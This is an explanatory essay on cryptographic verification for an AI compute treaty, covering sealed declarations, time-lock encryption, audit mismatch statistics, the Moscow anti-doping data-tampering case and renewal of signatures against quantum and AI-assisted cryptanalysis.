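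Either default for a keyholder who doesn't respond in time invites abuse. A government could stop a rival's research without giving a reason if silence means refusal, and an attacker could get a run approved by cutting a cable if silence means consent. Scher and colleagues would require both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a monitored run, which is a two-out-of-two threshold. If each inspector were independently unavailable 5 percent of the time, at least one would be missing almost 10 percent of the time. A day's delay at a centre with 9,000 chips would waste 216,000 chip-hours, so the treaty would need deputies on site.

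A ledger can more easily tolerate custodians who don't respond, because waiting is usually safe. The copies can keep growing while a root waits for signatures. Sealed evidence should stay sealed until enough custodians agree to open it, because opening it can't be undone. The old rules should remain in force until enough custodians vote to change them. As with a missed reporting slot, the other custodians should record who has not answered within a fixed period.

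Choosing the neutrals may be harder than choosing the threshold. IANA selects its keyholders from volunteers, but that works because most people accept IANA as the organiser, and A and B have no equivalent. They could agree on a list of nine candidates and take turns striking out names until each had removed three. This would remove the most obvious allies of both sides. It might also remove the states most willing to defy A or B, leaving three custodians that neither expects to cause trouble. They could use the same method to rank a few substitutes in advance, so that they would not have to negotiate a replacement during a crisis.

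## Opening sealed evidence in stages or at a fixed time

Custody thresholds determine who can open sealed evidence, but the parties must also agree on when to open it. The owner can reveal it in stages as relations improve, and stop if they get worse. Or the parties can set a date on which a file will open, even if the owner has changed its mind by then.

### A sealed map of every site

The United States has in the past proposed that North Korea begin by declaring its nuclear sites, weapons and materials. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept what amounted to a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for North Korea to commit to a complete list on the first day and reveal it one site at a time.

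Their list takes the form of a map. They lay a grid over an area of seven degrees by six, with a line at every minute of latitude and longitude, which gives

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200

points, each about a mile from the next. Every point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, and its coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the path from the root to the leaf. A leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would say "nothing", but outsiders could not tell which. North Korea would hand over only the root, which fits on a slip of paper.

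Each site's entry has several levels of detail. The top level gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the next level. That next level might give the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the top level early in the talks and keep the numbers sealed until shortly before an inspection.

The top level also contains two random numbers. North Korea chooses one, which stops others from guessing the contents. The inspectors supply the other, which proves that North Korea computed the commitment after receiving that number. It doesn't prove that the entries are recent, because North Korea could add the inspectors' number to a year-old list, and a computer can hash 151,200 short entries in about a second.

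Now suppose the United States suspects that a building is a nuclear site. It gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens that leaf. If the leaf describes a site, inspectors can visit it later. If the leaf is marked "nothing", a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. If the inspectors find a weapons plant, the root proves that North Korea left it out, and North Korea cannot add it to the map afterwards. A state that expects such questions has a good reason to declare everything at the start.

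### The same map for data centres

Suppose that, besides its monitored data centre, A has 200 smaller computing sites, some of them military, that it does not want to list. It could commit to a map of them instead. If A covers 36 degrees of latitude and 62 of longitude, roughly as China does, a one-minute grid has about 8 million squares. Opening one leaf then takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The entry for each square might have three levels:

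| Level | Contents | When A opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Whether the square contains a computing site | When B asks about the square |
| Middle | Owner, power supply and number of chips | A week before an inspection |
| Bottom | Serial numbers of the chips and a plan of the network | During the inspection, on site |

Every level and every empty square needs its own random number, as the earlier commitment to A's chip count did. Opening a leaf reveals the hash of the leaf next to it, so B would recognise the empty squares if they all had the same hash.

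The treaty would have to limit B's questions, perhaps to a dozen a year, or B could eventually reconstruct the whole map. With each question, B also reveals to A where it is looking and may hint at how it knew to look there.

A could try to cheat by marking thousands of empty fields as computing sites. A could then respond to a question about any square by saying that it had declared the site and offering an inspection next year. B therefore needs the right to visit any opened site within days, so that inspectors can find out whether a declared data centre is really an empty field.

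If A has made false entries, routine inspections are also more likely to find them when B picks the sites at random than when A picks them. Suppose 10 of the 200 entries are false. If B picks 20 sites at random, it has a 66 percent chance of including at least one false entry. If A decides the order, it can show B all 190 accurate entries first. Philippe and colleagues agree that random choice would give inspectors more confidence, but they think a state may prefer to start with sites that others already know about.

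A sealed map would protect A less than it would protect North Korea. Satellites can already find large data centres, so hiding locations helps only with smaller sites. The chip counts and network plans are probably more valuable secrets than the locations.

The word "escrow" is also a little misleading, because an ordinary escrow agent holds the documents and can hand them over, while here only the owner has the contents. If A leaves the treaty, B keeps only a 32-byte root, from which it can learn nothing. A could also stay in the treaty, destroy its random numbers and claim to have lost them. And if A omitted a site on the first day, the root binds A to a false map, and somebody still has to find the site.

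States can use this technique before they have agreed on anything. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggests that nuclear states commit to their current inventories now, so that they can later prove the history of particular weapons. A government or an AI company could do the same with its chips. Publishing a hash of the inventory every quarter would cost almost nothing, and inspectors who arrived years later would have a record to check that the owner could not have made up just before the inspection.

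### Passports for warheads and chips

Perry and Zhukov propose warhead passports that record what happens to each weapon over its life, not just where it is on one date, as a map does. Each entry has 11 fields, including the time, place, operation and people responsible. The owner seals each field separately, so it can reveal where a repair took place without revealing who did it.

The other state cannot tell which sealed entries concern the same warhead, or how many warheads there are. Entries for the same warhead are linked by a field that holds the hash of the previous entry, and the other state sees that field only if it asks to at one of the agreed intervals.

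Opening one field can reveal others. In an example from Perry and Zhukov, Russia asks about one entry and learns that the United States maintained a warhead at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Russia also asks for the link to the previous entry. Maintenance does not move a warhead, so Russia now knows the location in the previous entry too, even though that field is still sealed. Before agreeing to open a field, the owner should work out what the other side could deduce from it.

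Each entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time. In the prototype, producing this proof took about 37 minutes on a rented 16-core server, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. Perry and Zhukov estimate that 10,000 entries a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 gigabytes.

Those figures suggest that a passport for every AI chip would take very little computing power by the industry's standards. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips had one recorded event a year, their owners would have to prove about 55,000 entries a day, which would keep roughly 1,400 such servers busy.

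The proof shows only that the record obeys the rules, which a false record can also do. Perry and Zhukov therefore propose drawing the entries from the inventory systems that both countries already run for their own use. A state that fed false data into its own system could lose track of a nuclear weapon, and one that kept a second, false system would risk exposure by foreign intelligence. Data centre operators have a similar but weaker incentive to keep accurate records, because they need them to replace broken chips and bill customers.

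### Proving restraint without a treaty

Patton and Podvig go further in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025) by removing the need for a partner. In their main example, a state announces that it will keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos. It publishes the names and coordinates of all 300, along with a hashed list of the 200 empty ones. Every six months it opens one of the empty silos for commercial satellites to photograph.

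The state must not choose which silo. The day before, it takes a random number that the University of Chile publishes at a pre-announced time. The remainder when the first part of the number is divided by 200 selects one entry on the hashed list, and the next part selects another. The state reveals both entries, which anyone can check against the published hashes. The last digit of the random number decides between the two silos. A large public lottery such as EuroMillions would also work.

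Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles. It then has only 150 empty silos and must fill the other 50 lines of the list somehow. If it names 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a one in four chance of landing on a missile, and the chance of exposure within five years is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94 percent.

But it could instead list 50 of its empty silos twice. Every silo drawn would then be empty, and only drawing both copies of the same silo would expose the cheating. The chance of this is 0.25 percent each time, or about 2.5 percent over five years. Patton and Podvig draw two entries to guard against repeats, and acknowledge that the chance of finding one is small. It seems too small to deter anybody. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries are different would prevent this cheating.

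Their worked example also shows how easily a sealed list can leak. It hides each silo's name by adding a ten-digit random number before hashing. With 300 possible names, an attacker has to try 3 trillion combinations, which takes a modern graphics card a few minutes. The example's numbers may only be illustrative, but a real list would need random numbers of at least 39 digits.

The approach suits missiles better than AI. Removing a missile takes hours, and hiding 50 extra ones before every demonstration would mean about 100 loading and unloading operations every six months. A data centre can stop a forbidden job in seconds and restart it after the visitors leave, and satellites cannot photograph chips through a roof. If a state let observers or cameras inside, it could use the method to show that a building contains no chips, since emptying a large hall takes days.

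### Four uses of a time-lock

With a sealed map, a passport or a hashed list, the owner can always refuse to continue. Iran did so with its camera recordings until they had lost their value. A time-lock can take the decision out of the owner's hands, but the same term covers four different arrangements:

| Use | What happens on the date | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Readers may see a finding that was closed to them before | Somebody leaks it early |
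| Guaranteed release | A file opens even if a party objects | It opens at a dangerous moment |
| Delay | A change to the rules takes effect | An urgent repair has to wait |
| Deadline | Silence starts to count as consent | An attacker causes the silence |

Embargoes and guaranteed releases may need encryption. Delays and deadlines need only a rule and a ledger with reliable dates.

A delay protects the parties from a sudden takeover. Suppose hackers steal four of the five custodians' keys and vote to replace the fifth custodian with one they control. If the change takes effect at once, the fifth custodian is locked out before anyone notices. A 30-day delay gives the real keyholders time to see votes in the ledger that they never cast. The treaty could let any one of them suspend the change until they have all met in person. But revoking a stolen key should take effect immediately, so the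 delay should apply only to changes that give somebody new powers.

Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty gives a state automatic approval for a monitored training run if the treaty agency does not respond to the state's report of the run within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. The state may appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or the Executive Council.

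This is a reasonable compromise because it forces the agency to reply without forcing it to decide. Officials cannot block a project by ignoring it, and they never have to approve a run because they ran out of time. The remaining weakness is that an attacker could still stop the agency from replying. The agency could order a pause once it was back in contact, but even the largest run allowed takes only about 77 hours on 9,000 chips, so the run might already be finished.

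The ledger's fixed reporting slots offer a remedy. The agency would sign a short entry every day to show that it was working normally, and only days with an entry would count toward the 30. An attack would therefore pause the count. The state should be able to appeal after, say, five missing days, so that the agency could not pause the count itself by failing to sign.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

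Guaranteeing release requires a lock that can be opened without the owner's help. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes one that needs no keyholder, because the key to the file is the answer to a calculation that takes a known amount of time.

The calculation has to consist of steps that each depend on the one before, so that extra computers don't make it faster. A short key that readers could find by trying every possibility would not work, because a thousand computers could each try a thousandth of the keys and finish a thousand times sooner.

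Rivest and colleagues use repeated squaring. The maker of the puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n. The solver starts with a number a, squares it, divides by n, keeps the remainder, and then squares that. After t squarings the solver has

b = a^(2^t), keeping only the remainder after division by n.

For example, take p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, and start with 2. Squaring ten times modulo 253 gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Nobody knows a quick way to reach the tenth number without computing the other nine or finding p and q.

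The maker knows p and q, so it can take a shortcut. It divides 2^10, which is 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 220, and keeps the remainder, 144. Dividing 2^144 by 253 also leaves a remainder of 71. The shortcut saves little work here, but with an n of 2,048 binary digits the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs trillions. The maker adds the file's key to b, publishes the sum, and destroys p and q. Whoever finds b can subtract it from the sum to get the key and read the file.

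To set a puzzle for a chosen time, the maker multiplies the number of seconds by the number of squarings that a computer can do each second. At a million a second, a two-year puzzle needs about 63 trillion squarings. But if somebody has hardware ten times faster, two years becomes

730 ÷ 10 = 73 days,

or about ten weeks. Under a treaty, the state with the best chip designers could read its rival's evidence 21 months before anyone else, and nobody would know.

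A puzzle can also open late, because the delay starts only when someone begins solving it. A reader who starts a year after publication finishes a year late. To open every file on time, somebody has to keep a computer running for the whole period for each one. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might suit periods of less than a month, and recommended trusted agents when the timing had to be precise.

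Rivest tested how well anyone can predict such a delay. In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary with a time capsule that would be opened when somebody solved his puzzle, LCS35. He meant the puzzle to take 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explains that he started from an estimated 1999 speed of 3,000 squarings a second and assumed that computers would become about 65 times faster over that period. He therefore set the puzzle to require roughly 80 trillion squarings.

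Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019, 15 years early (MIT CSAIL, *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, 2019). His software had run for three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A second team finished on 10 May after only two months, using reprogrammable chips it had configured for squaring.

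Rivest underestimated how fast the squarings could be done. His forecast implied about 195,000 a second by 2034, but Fabrot averaged about 780,000 and the second team about 15 million. Those errors are much larger than the factor of two Rivest joked about, which he based on the puzzle lasting 20 years instead of 35. It lasted that long mainly because nobody started on it sooner with good equipment, and treaty members could not assume that a rival government would be as slow to start.

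### Encrypting a file to a future date

The other approach relies on keyholders who have very little to do. Rivest and colleagues described agents who would each publish a new secret every hour. Anyone could lock a file so that it opened only when enough agents had published their secrets for a chosen hour. The agents would never see the file.

A network called the League of Entropy now makes this practical. Its members, who include companies and universities, run software called drand to produce public random numbers. At regular intervals they jointly sign the number of the current round with a threshold signature. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses this signature as a decryption key. At the time of the paper, the network had 23 machines, any 13 of which could produce the signature, and it signed a round every 30 seconds. To lock a file for 30 days, a user would encrypt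 it to the round 86,400 after the current one.

The method depends on a pairing, a function e that combines two points on mathematical curves and turns multipliers into exponents:

e(xG, yH) = e(G, H)^(xy).

Let s be the network's secret key, which no single machine holds. The network publishes sG, where G is a fixed point. Let H be the point that corresponds to the chosen round. The user picks a random number r, publishes rG along with the locked file, and locks the file with

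e(sG, H)^r = e(G, H)^(rs).

When the round arrives, the network publishes its signature, sH. Anyone can then compute

e(rG, sH) = e(G, H)^(rs),

which is the same value, and open the file. Before that date, a reader has neither r nor sH.

The main attraction for a treaty is that a custodian cannot hold back one embarrassing file. The custodians sign only the date, and one signature opens every file due then. To keep its own evidence closed, A would have to persuade enough custodians to stop signing altogether. Everyone would notice, and files about B would stay closed too.

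If the file should not become public, the inspectors can first encrypt it with B's public key and then time-lock the result, so that only B can read it after the date. Gailly and colleagues also suggest having the network sign a statement of conditions instead of a round number. Custodians could sign "A has refused entry for 14 days", and the signature would open a file locked to those words. But somebody would have to judge whether A had refused, so custodians would again face the pressure that a fixed date avoids.

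drand's *Timelock Encryption* warns that if enough members of the League of Entropy conspired, they could produce all future signatures and open every file early. A large quantum computer could also break the encryption. If the League ever closed, its members would delete their keys, and files locked to later dates would stay locked.

The service has been very reliable so far. Gailly and colleagues reported no downtime between August 2020 and the time they wrote, and the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100 percent availability over 90 days in 2026. But according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*, the operators closed one of their networks and told its users to move to another. A file already locked to a future round of the old network cannot be moved this way.

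The members also share software. In February 2025 one of them reported a serious flaw that had been in the code since the previous June (McClurg 2025, *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*). The developers released a fix the next day. They are confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major installation, because an attack would have been obvious. Still, for eight months a threshold of 13 offered less protection than it appeared to, because the flaw could have affected every machine running that version.

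The treaty's custodians could run their own network with separately written software. They could also split a file's key in two and lock one half with their own network and the other with the League of Entropy's. Conspirators would then have to corrupt both networks to open the file early, but a failure of either would keep it closed. Splitting the key seems worthwhile for an embargo of a few months. For a file that must open, locking a full copy with each network would be better.

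No time-lock guarantees that the file contains anything useful. Rivest and colleagues point out that an observer cannot tell a locked message from locked junk until the date arrives. If A sealed its own evidence, B might wait a year for a file of random digits. The auditing environment inside A's data centre could prevent this. Its three clusters would check the evidence against the hashes in the ledger, encrypt it themselves, and release the locked file only if all three copies were identical.

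### When the date falls in a crisis

Once other people hold a time-locked file, even the person who locked it cannot stop it from opening. That is the purpose of a guaranteed release and also the main argument against it. Suppose state A agrees, while its relations with state B are calm, that the plans of its data centres will open on 1 September. If the two states come close to war in August over something else, B's generals will still receive a map of A's most valuable computers and their power supplies.

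If A knows that a file will expose its cheating in September, it might also use the time until then to finish the forbidden project or leave the treaty. A banned run can take as little as a few days, so a delay of several months gives a cheating state far more time than it needs.

On the other hand, if somebody can cancel a release, they are likely to do it when the release matters most. Governments find reasons to postpone bad news, and A and B might even agree to bury a finding that embarrassed them both. A clean result released on schedule during a crisis could also calm people, who would have more reason to believe it because nobody chose the timing in response to the crisis.

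The best solution is probably to open only the findings at a fixed time, because the inspectors have already reduced them to a few numbers. Raw traffic, model weights and building plans could do permanent harm if released, so they should stay under the ordinary custody rule, with B and two neutrals needed to open A's evidence.

The parties could allow the release of findings to be postponed briefly without giving anyone a veto. The three neutral custodians, C, D and E, would each keep a copy of the locked file and publish it on the release date. The time-lock stops all three from opening it early. After the release date, any one of them can publish it, so A would have to win over all three to suppress it. If all three honestly agree that the moment is dangerous, they can hold the file back for 30 days, and the treaty could let them do this twice. They would have to record each postponement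 and their reasons in the ledger.

### A timetable for entry 2,417

The certifying inspectors filed entry 2,417, the clean finding on A's records, on 22 April. They, A, B and the custodians could read all or most of it immediately, so the timetable determines only when everyone else can read it. If the checks had failed, B would have known the same day.

| Date | What happens | Type of time-lock |
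|---|---|---|
| 22 April | The ledger receives the entry, with commitments in place of the restricted fields. A receives a draft of the public version | None |
| 6 May | A's time to object to the draft ends, and silence counts as consent. The inspectors lock the final text and give copies to C, D and E | Deadline |
| 22 May | The public version opens, with the rule, the result, the confidence bound and the dissent | Embargo and guaranteed release |
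| 21 July | Last possible date for the public version, after two postponements | Limit on postponement |
| 22 April, one year later | Other treaty members can read the method, the software version and the custody references | Guaranteed release |
| No date | A's traffic and private manifest stay sealed | None |

A must object before the inspectors lock the text, because they cannot correct a file once others hold copies. If A spotted a trade secret on 10 May, the custodians could only delete their copies and hope that none had leaked. A may ask the inspectors to remove secrets, but not to soften the result. The neutral team leader makes the final decision by 6 May.

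When the public version opens, readers can check it against the commitments in the ledger since 22 April. They need both the text and the random numbers to do this, so the inspectors lock both in the same file. If the hashes match, nobody rewrote the result during the month it was closed.

The embargo on this finding depends partly on the good behaviour of those who have already read it. B has had the full entry since 22 April and could give it to a newspaper at any time. Encryption cannot prevent this, so the treaty needs a penalty for early disclosure. The guaranteed release is more robust than the embargo because it works even if A, B and two of the neutrals all want the finding kept secret.

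The version for other governments is held back for a year because it describes the checks in detail, and an attacker could use it to look for weaknesses in software the inspectors were still using. The inspectors should have replaced version 2.1 by the following April. If they haven't, C, D and E could postpone that release too, but only by the same 60 days, which would give the inspectors until 21 June to finish.

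## Resolving mismatches and keeping the record sound for decades

Entry 2,417 was easy to agree on because all 3,000 records passed. Sooner or later a record will fail, and the two governments will have to work out whether a machine broke or somebody cheated.

### Three ways to fail a check

Cankaya's design allows for three failures, and B learns something different from each.

| Failure | What B learns | Innocent causes |
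|---|---|---|
| A's plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash | A no longer has the data that the tap captured | Broken drive, flipped bit, wrong file |
| The replay gives a different output | The job in the manifest did not produce the recorded answer | Wrong batch size, unlogged software update, chip error |
| The checking computers disagree | At least one of them is wrong, but A's record may be fine | Software bug, hardware fault |

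If the plaintext is missing or wrong, A fails the challenge outright. A recomputed every hash on the day of capture, so its copy matched then and has since been altered or lost. The clusters in the auditing environment can test for the most innocent explanation, a single flipped bit. A group of 150 packets of 200 bytes contains 240,000 bits. The clusters can flip each one in turn and hash the result, which takes well under a minute. If one flip produces the stored hash, they have recovered the original record, and A gained nothing from the error. Ayer diagnosed the ruined certificate log the same way.

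If the replay fails, the clusters can try a short list of likely mistakes, such as a neighbouring batch size or the previous software version. If the approved model then reproduces the whole answer, the error was in the manifest. The parties should agree on this list beforehand, or A could spend weeks suggesting new explanations.

A momentary chip error is harder to confirm because nobody can repeat it. But the clusters can feed the recorded answer back into the approved model and check whether it would have produced each token given the ones before it. One wrong token in 500 probably means a chip error, whereas an answer written by a different model will usually show discrepancies throughout.

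When the clusters disagree, no result leaves the environment. A's cluster might be blocking an unfavourable result, or B's might be signalling one of A's secrets. The parties should repeat the check on spare machines rather than let the majority decide, because A relies on its own cluster to stop the other clusters from leaking its data. If the same cluster keeps disagreeing, its owner should have to replace it and let the other parties examine it.

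### How often an honest state fails

Cankaya points out that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating based on ambiguous technical evidence.

Nobody knows how often an honest data centre would fail a check, because nobody has run such a system. Suppose one check in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason. The chance of at least one mismatch in a 3,000-check audit is then

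1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 26 percent.

With four audits a year, an honest A has a 70 percent chance of at least one mismatch every year.

Now suppose B believes beforehand that there is a 2 percent chance that A is falsifying one record in a thousand. Such a state would produce at least one mismatch about 96 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 audits, B would expect 20 of cheating states, about 19 of them with a mismatch, and 980 of honest states, about 254 of them with a mismatch. If B hears only that an audit found a mismatch, the chance that A is cheating is

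19 ÷ (19 + 254) ≈ 7 percent.

B can learn much more from the number of mismatches.

| Mismatches in 3,000 checks | Chance if A is honest | Chance if A falsifies 0.1% of records | B's estimate that A is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 22% | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 22% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 18% | 94% |

If the audit finds exactly one mismatch, B should be slightly less suspicious than before, because a state cheating at this rate would typically produce about three. Newspapers would probably still report the mismatch as proof of cheating.

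The table assumes that mismatches are independent, but one faulty server could cause dozens. Inspectors should therefore count separate causes as well as failed records. A cautious cheat could also hide among the innocent errors. If A falsified only one record in 10,000, B would expect 0.6 mismatches per audit instead of 0.3, and would need years of audits to notice. Reducing the innocent error rate is therefore as important as checking more records. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

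### An escalation ladder

Cankaya leaves the investigation out of scope because it is partly political. The ladder below is an illustration, with deadlines counted from the first mismatch.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The clusters rerun the record on spare machines and try the agreed list of innocent explanations | 24 hours |
| Widen the sample | B draws 30,000 more records from the same quarter | Day 10 |
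| Examine the hardware | Inspectors from both states test the server, drives and tap involved | Day 30 |
| Joint inquiry | A, B and neutral inspectors question staff, compare custody records and may ask to open sealed evidence | Day 60 |
| Referral | The inspectors certify what they found, and the treaty's council takes up the case | Day 75 |

The wider sample should resolve most cases. Among 30,000 records, A would average three mismatches if it were honest and 33 if it falsified one record in a thousand. Suppose the parties agree to continue only if at least 12 mismatches remain unexplained. An honest state would reach 12 in about one of every 14,000 samples, and a state falsifying one record in a thousand would stay below 12 in about one of every 100,000. A state falsifying three records in 10,000 would average 12, so it would have a roughly even chance of staying below 12.

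A should have to preserve the relevant drives and logs within an hour of the first mismatch, before anyone knows whether it matters. B also needs protection while the ladder runs, because a banned training run may take only a few days. B could draw a small sample of current traffic every day until the case closes. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, warns that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model produces information but no warning. He recommends rapid challenges and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

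If anyone misses a deadline, the next step should begin automatically, so that neither side can stall. If A refuses access, the case should go straight to the council.

Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably determine whether a mismatch came from technical error or malice. That seems unrealistic, since a cosmic ray leaves no trace. The inspectors should be able to close a case as "cause unknown" and keep a running count. At the assumed error rate, an honest A would average 1.2 mismatches a year and have five or more in fewer than one year in 100.

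### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

A doping dispute shows how investigators can tell tampering from maintenance. In 2016 Professor Richard McLaren reported to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) that a Moscow laboratory was hiding Russian athletes' positive drug tests. The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the later dispute in *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*. According to its award, a deputy sports minister chose which athletes to "save", and the laboratory then reported their samples as clean and falsified its own database to match.

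WADA asked for the database, but Russian investigators had sealed the laboratory for a criminal case and refused access. On 30 October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the records for 2012 to 2015, according to a later Court of Arbitration for Sport award. In September 2018 WADA readmitted Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA receive authentic data by the end of the year. WADA's team travelled to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree on terms of access. It copied more than 23 terabytes of data between 10 and 17 January 2019.

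By then somebody had altered the data, and the work continued while the visitors were copying.

| Date | Changes to the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Clock set back to 2015; at least 450 database backups deleted; free space overwritten with zeros; second disk formatted; record of these commands deleted |
| 1–9 January 2019 | 19,982 files and folders deleted |
| 8 January | Clock set back to May 2015; database replaced with an older version |
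| 16 January | Clock on another server set back; one disk formatted and free space on another overwritten |

On 8 January the person responsible tried to return the clock to the correct date but confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August.

The most serious changes concerned messages between laboratory staff. Somebody altered three, invented ten and deleted 25. In one original message from July 2013, an employee told a colleague he would soon hand something over. The altered version had a different sender and recipient, and described a scheme to make samples look dirty and collect bonuses from athletes. WADA (2021) explained the forgeries as an attempt to frame the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had exposed the cover-up.

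Investigators discovered the tampering by comparing the whistleblower's copy with the 2019 data, from which hundreds of suspected positive tests had disappeared (WADA, 2019). But the copy had a weak chain of custody. WADA withheld two of the copy's files to protect a confidential witness, and RUSADA's expert argued that nobody could verify that the copy was genuine.

The arbitrators avoided this objection by relying first on traces on the laboratory's own disks. WADA's experts had recovered deleted files that still contained the original wording of the altered messages. The altered messages' identification numbers were out of order, and one message was too long for the original space, so the database had split it between two places. The recovered text matched the whistleblower's copy. When WADA's lawyer asked how messages that never existed could have got into the deleted files, RUSADA's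 expert said he had no explanation. The arbitrators then accepted the copy as support for the other allegations about the messages.

RUSADA argued that the system administrator had been doing routine maintenance on an unstable system. Russian experts said he had deleted the backups to free up space, but the disk was about 93 percent empty. A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability. The administrator was reportedly ill with pneumonia and was never cross-examined. The arbitrators also found it implausible that anyone would do so much innocent work on disputed evidence without telling WADA.

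WADA had asked for four years of sanctions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport imposed two, starting in December 2020, and kept Russia's flag out of the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships. The court held RUSADA responsible even though WADA had not accused the agency of tampering. It reasoned that otherwise a government could interfere and its anti-doping agency could plead innocence. RUSADA (2021) objected that the court had punished it over data it never had access to. An AI treaty could avoid some of this unfairness by making the state itself responsible for authentic evidence, including evidence held by its companies.

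The case took 23 months from the copying of the data to the arbitrators' award, and not all of the deleted evidence was recovered. The Associated Press reported that the arbitrators concluded nobody would ever know how many athletes had cheated.

A treaty ledger would be designed to give B and the neutrals copies with a documented history before any dispute, whereas WADA obtained its copy by luck. If A set back its clock, the dates in those copies would not change. But the copies would contain only hashes of A's traffic, so if A destroyed the traffic itself, B and the neutrals could prove that it was missing, though not learn what it contained.

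### Revoking a stolen key

Over several decades, thieves will probably steal some of the keys used to sign the ledger. The owner of a stolen key must revoke it, which means announcing that nobody should accept new signatures made with it. If revocation also cancelled every old signature, one theft could invalidate years of findings, and a state could disown an embarrassing entry by falsely claiming that its key was stolen.

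The ledger's dates prevent most of this damage. A thief who copies an inspector's key on 3 May can sign a false report and date it April, but cannot insert it under a root that the custodians signed in April. All entries under the April roots therefore remain valid.

The time of the theft may be unknown. The daily check for unrecognised signatures, described earlier, can help if keyholders confirm each check with a second key stored elsewhere. Suppose the inspector last did this on 12 May, then went on leave and discovered the theft on 20 May. Entries confirmed up to 12 May stand. The status tree marks later entries as "in doubt", and the inspector has a week to confirm or reject each one, giving reasons.

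This does not work for keys inside AI chips, which sign logs automatically, so no person can recognise a false entry from memory.

### Renewing old proofs

Mathematical progress can also weaken a signature, even if nobody steals the key. The parties can protect old entries by timestamping them again before that happens.

Suppose the parties expect their signature method to fail around 2040. In 2035 they gather all the old entries with their signatures, hash everything with a newer function, and sign the new root with a newer method. By 2045 anyone may be able to forge a 2026 signature, but the forgery won't appear under the 2035 root. A signature's presence under that root proves that it existed in 2035, when only the keyholder could have made it. The parties repeat the process before the newer method weakens.

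Moving the ledger to a new hash function requires hashing the original data again, not just the old hashes. If someone later finds a second document with the same old hash, a new hash computed only from that old hash would match both documents.

Attacks on hash functions usually become practical in stages. Creating two new documents with the same hash is easier than finding a match for an existing document. Once the easier attack is practical, A could create a matching pair, file one document and later present the other, so the parties must stop using the function for new entries. Entries filed before then remain safe until the harder attack is practical, which gives the parties time to renew them.

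Renewing the ledger itself takes seconds, but A's stored traffic is much larger. A 28-terabyte drive takes about 31 hours to read at 250 megabytes a second. A can read all its drives at once, so it could rehash the entire archive in a few days. B can't see the traffic, so it should draw another 3,000 records at random and have the auditing environment check them against both the old and new hashes.

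Perry and Zhukov propose joining two hash functions. If one fails, the other still protects the record while the parties replace the failed one.

Renewal does not protect secrets that somebody has already copied. A spy who steals an encrypted file today can keep it and read it once the encryption fails, which is another reason to keep sealed evidence in a vault.

### Quantum computers and AI codebreakers

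A large quantum computer would break most of the digital signatures in use today. The American standards institute NIST has approved replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on high-dimensional grids called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. SLH-DSA suits a ledger because the ledger already depends on hashes. Its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes instead of 64, but five custodians signing one root a day would add only about 14 megabytes a year. Each custodian could also sign with ML-DSA, and readers could require both signatures to be valid.

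In 2026 AI systems began finding flaws in this kind of mathematics. HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme, was a candidate for a NIST standard until 29 July, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human guidance, had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. The resulting attack's running time still grows exponentially with key size, but HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. Human researchers had come close to the same finding. One of them, Daan van Gent, said that only one modest step was missing (Leiden University, 2026).

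The model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, in a version weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. CyberScoop noted that neither flaw affects software now in use. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* mentions preliminary and limited progress against two hash functions, Poseidon and the outdated SHA-1. None of these results breaks SHA-256, ML-DSA or SLH-DSA.

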